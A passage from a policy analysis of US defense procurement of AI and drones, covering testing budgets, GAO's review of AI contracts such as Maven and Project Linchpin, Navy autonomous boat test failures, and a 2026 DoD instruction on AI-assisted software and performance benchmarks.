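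ExecutiveGov divides the $53.6 billion drone request into five categories: $16.9 billion for unmanned systems, $14.4 billion for defenses against drones, $13.5 billion for logistics under attack, $4.5 billion for collaborative autonomy, and $4.3 billion for institutional systems and personnel. No category is specifically for testing, though any of them could include it. If DoD spent 1 percent of the total on testing, it would spend $536 million, about 14 times the Pentagon-level line for developmental testing.

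DoD could probably afford a lot of testing for cheap drones. In December 2025 it launched a program to buy about 340,000 small drones over two years for $1 billion, or roughly $2,900 each. Suppose it buys 20 designs and flies each one 230 times to show 99 percent reliability. At the hypothetical price of $2,000 a trial used earlier, the testing would cost $9.2 million, less than 1 percent of the program's budget.

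Retesting raises the cost sharply. If companies retrain their software every two weeks and testers repeat the full test each time, testing 20 designs costs about $480 million over two years, nearly half the program's budget. If 80 percent of the evidence carries over between versions, the cost falls to about $96 million. Cost is therefore a weak excuse for skipping the initial test of a drone that DoD buys in bulk, but a serious obstacle to testing every update.

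Money also can't buy tests immediately if the ranges and specialists don't exist. The operational test office, DOT&E, has called for investment to close gaps in testing unmanned systems and to recruit and train people who understand AI, even as the administration proposed cutting the office's funding. The House Armed Services Committee has proposed regional test hubs and a central repository of test sites that companies and universities could make available. This would make better use of existing ranges, but the House bill containing it is not yet law.

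### Contracts that pay for testing

DoD buys some products meant to show whether AI is predictable. In early 2024 its AI office chose Scale AI, a company that prepares data for AI developers, to build a framework for testing large language models for military use. The Army's Project Linchpin, which is building shared infrastructure for AI, has a contract for test-and-evaluation services.

DARPA also pays for research on the problem. Its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025) invited proposals for work on attacking battlefield AI to find its weaknesses before an enemy does. Its *Information Processing Techniques Office Office-Wide* call lists "assured" AI systems and "trustworthy, understandable AI" among its goals. Neither program buys weapons, and the research could succeed without any military service ever requiring the resulting methods.

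These contracts show demand for information about reliability, but whether they create demand for reliability itself depends on what DoD does with the results. A testing company gets paid whether the model passes or fails, and the model's developer loses nothing unless a buyer acts on the report. In the Army's drone example, DoD could pay the testers who found that the drone was overconfident and still pay the drone company in full.

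### Which testing terms reach AI contracts

The best evidence on contracts comes from GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026). The auditors studied 13 AI acquisitions at DoD and three civilian agencies, read 44 contracts and agreements awarded between September 2018 and February 2025, and interviewed the officials in charge. Four of the acquisitions were DoD's: Maven, Project Linchpin, an Air Force chatbot called NIPRGPT, and Cyclops, which is targeting software for the Army's planned XM-30 combat vehicle. GAO chose the 13 for variety, so we can't infer from them how common a practice is.

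Maven is the most useful case because its contracts changed over time. Officials told GAO that DoD first funded the program without well-defined or documented requirements because it wanted new capabilities as quickly as possible. They then couldn't hold vendors accountable for the weekly deliverables the program needed. They have since written more detailed AI requirements into follow-on contracts and are adding metrics and requirements for model performance.

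This example gives some support to both the speed view and the market view. Buyers put speed first at the start, as critics would expect. Those who wanted a usable product later found that they needed measurable terms, and nobody had to cite Directive 3000.09 to persuade them. With the new terms, Maven has the first two steps of paying demand, a requirement and a contract clause. GAO doesn't report that any vendor lost payment for failing to meet those terms.

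Maven's officials also gave several vendors relatively small contracts to try out their products before committing to larger purchases. These trials give a company a commercial reason to perform well even if the first contract has weak terms. Their effect on reliability depends on what the officials measured, since a vendor could win on speed or ease of use.

A civilian case shows how a faster route to a contract can prevent testing even when nobody waives a testing rule. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) wanted generative AI to help communities write disaster plans. It couldn't award a new contract in time to meet its deadlines, so it used an existing one, which limited the AI terms it could add. As a result, officials couldn't require the vendor to do further testing after the award to improve the planning features.

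DoD faces a similar risk with other transaction agreements, which are mostly exempt from the ordinary federal contracting regulation. These agreements can attract companies that don't usually sell to the government, but officials must decide which protections to include because the standard clauses aren't there by default. DoD used these agreements for the four AI companies with $200 million ceilings. GAO describes the agreements only briefly, so the ceilings alone don't show that a company had to meet a reliability standard to receive the money.

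None of the four agencies required its officials to record lessons from AI purchases systematically, and officials at all of them said they had been left to work out how to buy AI on their own. DoD's 2022 Responsible AI plan called for an acquisition toolkit with standard clauses for testing and performance monitoring, but the toolkit was still under development in September 2025. A contracting officer who wants a calibration clause may therefore have to write one from scratch, without knowing whether another office has already tried one.

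GAO recommended that DoD require officials to collect these lessons, including good contract clauses, and submit them to a government-wide repository. DoD agreed. Sharing a clause that had held up in a dispute with a vendor would probably increase paying demand more than another statement of principles, because other offices could copy it.

### When failures cost sellers money

Perhaps the clearest reported case involves the Navy's autonomous boats. According to press reports in August 2025, one boat stalled during a test off California the previous month, and another hit it and jumped over its deck. In a separate test, an autonomous boat suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it, capsizing the support boat and throwing its captain into the water. The reports attributed the incidents to software failures and human error. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial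 technology for the military, then reportedly paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied control software for some of the boats.

If the reports are right, a failure in testing put a supplier's revenue at risk, which partly supports the market view. But the accounts of the pause came from unnamed people, and a pause may end with the company receiving the full amount. The failure was also a visible collision, whereas a recognition error often leaves no trace. There is also no sign that Directive 3000.09 caused the pause. If the boats were unarmed, the directive didn't apply to them, and officials might simply have refused to keep paying for boats that crashed.

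The wider effort continued and grew. DroneXL (2026) notes that the Wall Street Journal reported a string of test failures in September 2025, and that late that year DoD moved Replicator, the Biden-era program to field large numbers of autonomous systems, to Special Operations Command. DroneXL attributes the move to Replicator's difficulty meeting its fielding targets, though the test failures may also have contributed. DoD then requested $54.6 billion for Replicator's successor group.

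GAO reports that the Army rejected an offer for the XM-30's targeting software because of its price. The license fees would have been around $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year across the fleet. The Army is looking for a cheaper license. By contrast, none of GAO's four DoD cases includes a sale lost because the AI was unreliable.

Two civilian cases show that performance sometimes affects a purchase and sometimes doesn't. The Department of Veterans Affairs retired a tool that searched survey responses for signs of suicidal thoughts, because it didn't improve on existing tools enough to justify the extra cost. FEMA officials found that software for assessing disaster damage from images struggled to tell different types of dwellings apart. They also expected it to be less accurate in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the vendor but didn't document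 the problem, and FEMA chose to use that vendor for another 12 months. (It has since retired the software. GAO doesn't give the reason.)

The FEMA officials' concern about new regions also applies when a military service sends a drone trained on one landscape to fight in another. The officials had noticed the weakness, which is often the hardest part. But there was no record of it, so an official in another region had no way of knowing about it, and a weakness can't affect the price if the next buyer doesn't know it exists.

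There is even less evidence of companies winning because their AI was more reliable. Maven's trial contracts could have produced such a case, and so could Project Agincourt's competitions. A case would count only if officials published enough about the results to show that the winner made fewer mistakes, not just that it was cheaper or ready sooner. Agincourt's office may help decide whether such a case emerges, because it is likely to influence both DoD's spending on autonomy and its testing priorities, according to National Law Review.

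### The September software instruction

The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction that took effect on 8 September, is the most direct attempt so far to apply reliability rules to ordinary suppliers. It covers programs of any dollar value and software that companies develop on DoD's behalf. Unlike Directive 3000.09, it isn't limited to weapons.

Suppose a contractor uses an AI assistant to rewrite the function that lets an operator abort a drone's attack. Because the instruction treats AI-written code as unverified, reviewers must search it for logical errors and subtle bugs, and a person must approve the change. The developers remain accountable for the result, and Harper (2026) notes in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that staff could be held responsible if things go badly.

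This protects DoD from some mistakes but gives the maker of the AI assistant only an indirect reason to prevent them. The contractor pays for checking the code, so if one assistant's code takes two hours to check and another's takes ten, the contractor will probably pay more for the first. The assistant's maker would then gain from reliability even if no DoD contract mentioned it.

Another provision may matter more for the systems DoD buys. For each "AI-enabled capability", the responsible office must define measurable performance benchmarks, verify before deployment that the results are satisfactory, and monitor performance while the system is in use. Read broadly, this would cover the language model that ranks targets for a headquarters, which probably falls outside both Directive 3000.09 and the testers' AI manual. However, the provision is in a section on AI in software development, so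 an office might argue that it covers only programmers' tools. The phrase "while the AI-enabled capability is in operation" supports the broader reading.

Each office sets its own benchmarks. The instruction has no minimum score and doesn't require calibrated confidence, so an office could choose a demanding test on data the vendor has never seen or a few easy questions. The instruction also doesn't require the benchmark to appear in the contract or payment to depend on it. It therefore covers the first and third steps toward paying demand, the requirement and the test, and leaves the contract and the payment to the buyer.

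The instruction does use contracts for other purposes, such as the data and audit guarantees for AI services mentioned earlier. Contracts must also give the government access to software performance data. To keep their software in use, vendors must report critical security vulnerabilities. DoD could extend this reporting rule to known errors in a model's answers, which would give it the kind of warning it lost in the dispute with Anthropic.

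Some of the instruction's other rules favor speed. Offices are to treat testing as continuous instead of as a final gate, and to delegate decisions to the lowest practical level. The instruction makes other transaction agreements one of the two default methods for buying software through DoD's preferred pathway, so officials will more often have to negotiate testing terms themselves. It doesn't cover software in the research and prototyping budgets until that software moves into acquisition or operational use. Offices may also request exceptions through an internal website, and the instruction leaves the procedure to a separate document.

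Offices must also record which models, versions and major datasets they used to generate or test software. Code.mil's *AI & Agentic Workflow Design and Governance*, guidance for Pentagon software teams, refers to a draft instruction that introduces a similar record, called an AI bill of materials. If a model writes faulty code, DoD could use such records to find every program that used it. The records would also make it easier to trace mistakes to a supplier, which is necessary before anyone can withhold payment for them.

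### Whether developers have changed their general models

Part of the market view is that military demand will make AI more predictable for everyone, which depends on developers changing the models they sell to all customers. There is no public evidence, including in GAO's review and the public record of the Anthropic dispute, that a frontier developer has done this because of a DoD reliability requirement, though one could have done so without explaining why.

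There is evidence of separate versions for government use, such as Anthropic's Claude Gov. GAO also notes that developers fine-tune models for particular uses, including at federal agencies. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a narrower set of examples. It could make one version of a model better at reading military reports without changing the version that hospitals use.

The money at stake probably isn't enough to change that. The four AI companies could receive up to $200 million each under their 2025 agreements, or $800 million in total. Corporate investment in AI exceeded $250 billion in 2024, according to research that GAO cites, so the agreements amount to about 0.3 percent of one year's investment. A developer probably wouldn't redesign its main model for that amount unless the change also helped its other customers. The $46 billion that DoD wants for AI infrastructure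 is much larger, but it is still a request, and it would buy government-owned infrastructure, not more reliable models.

DoD's data rules also block one of the easier ways to improve AI models. If programmers working on military software find that an AI assistant often mishandles the code that shuts down a motor, the cheapest fix might be to train the next general model on their corrections. But the September instruction forbids training outside models on government data and prompts, which makes sense because the prompts could reveal how a weapon works. The developer could still write similar examples of its own, but only if someone described the fault to it in enough detail, and it would have to pay for the work itself.

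The General Services Administration, a civilian agency that buys for the whole government, may be better placed to influence general models. It runs a platform that gives agencies access to several companies' models. Its officials told GAO that they test leading models for reliability before awarding multi-year contracts, and test again to see whether new versions justify their often much higher prices. Because the agency wants models for common office tasks, a developer that did badly would have reason to fix the version it sells to everyone. GAO doesn't report whether any developer has won or lost a contract because of these tests.
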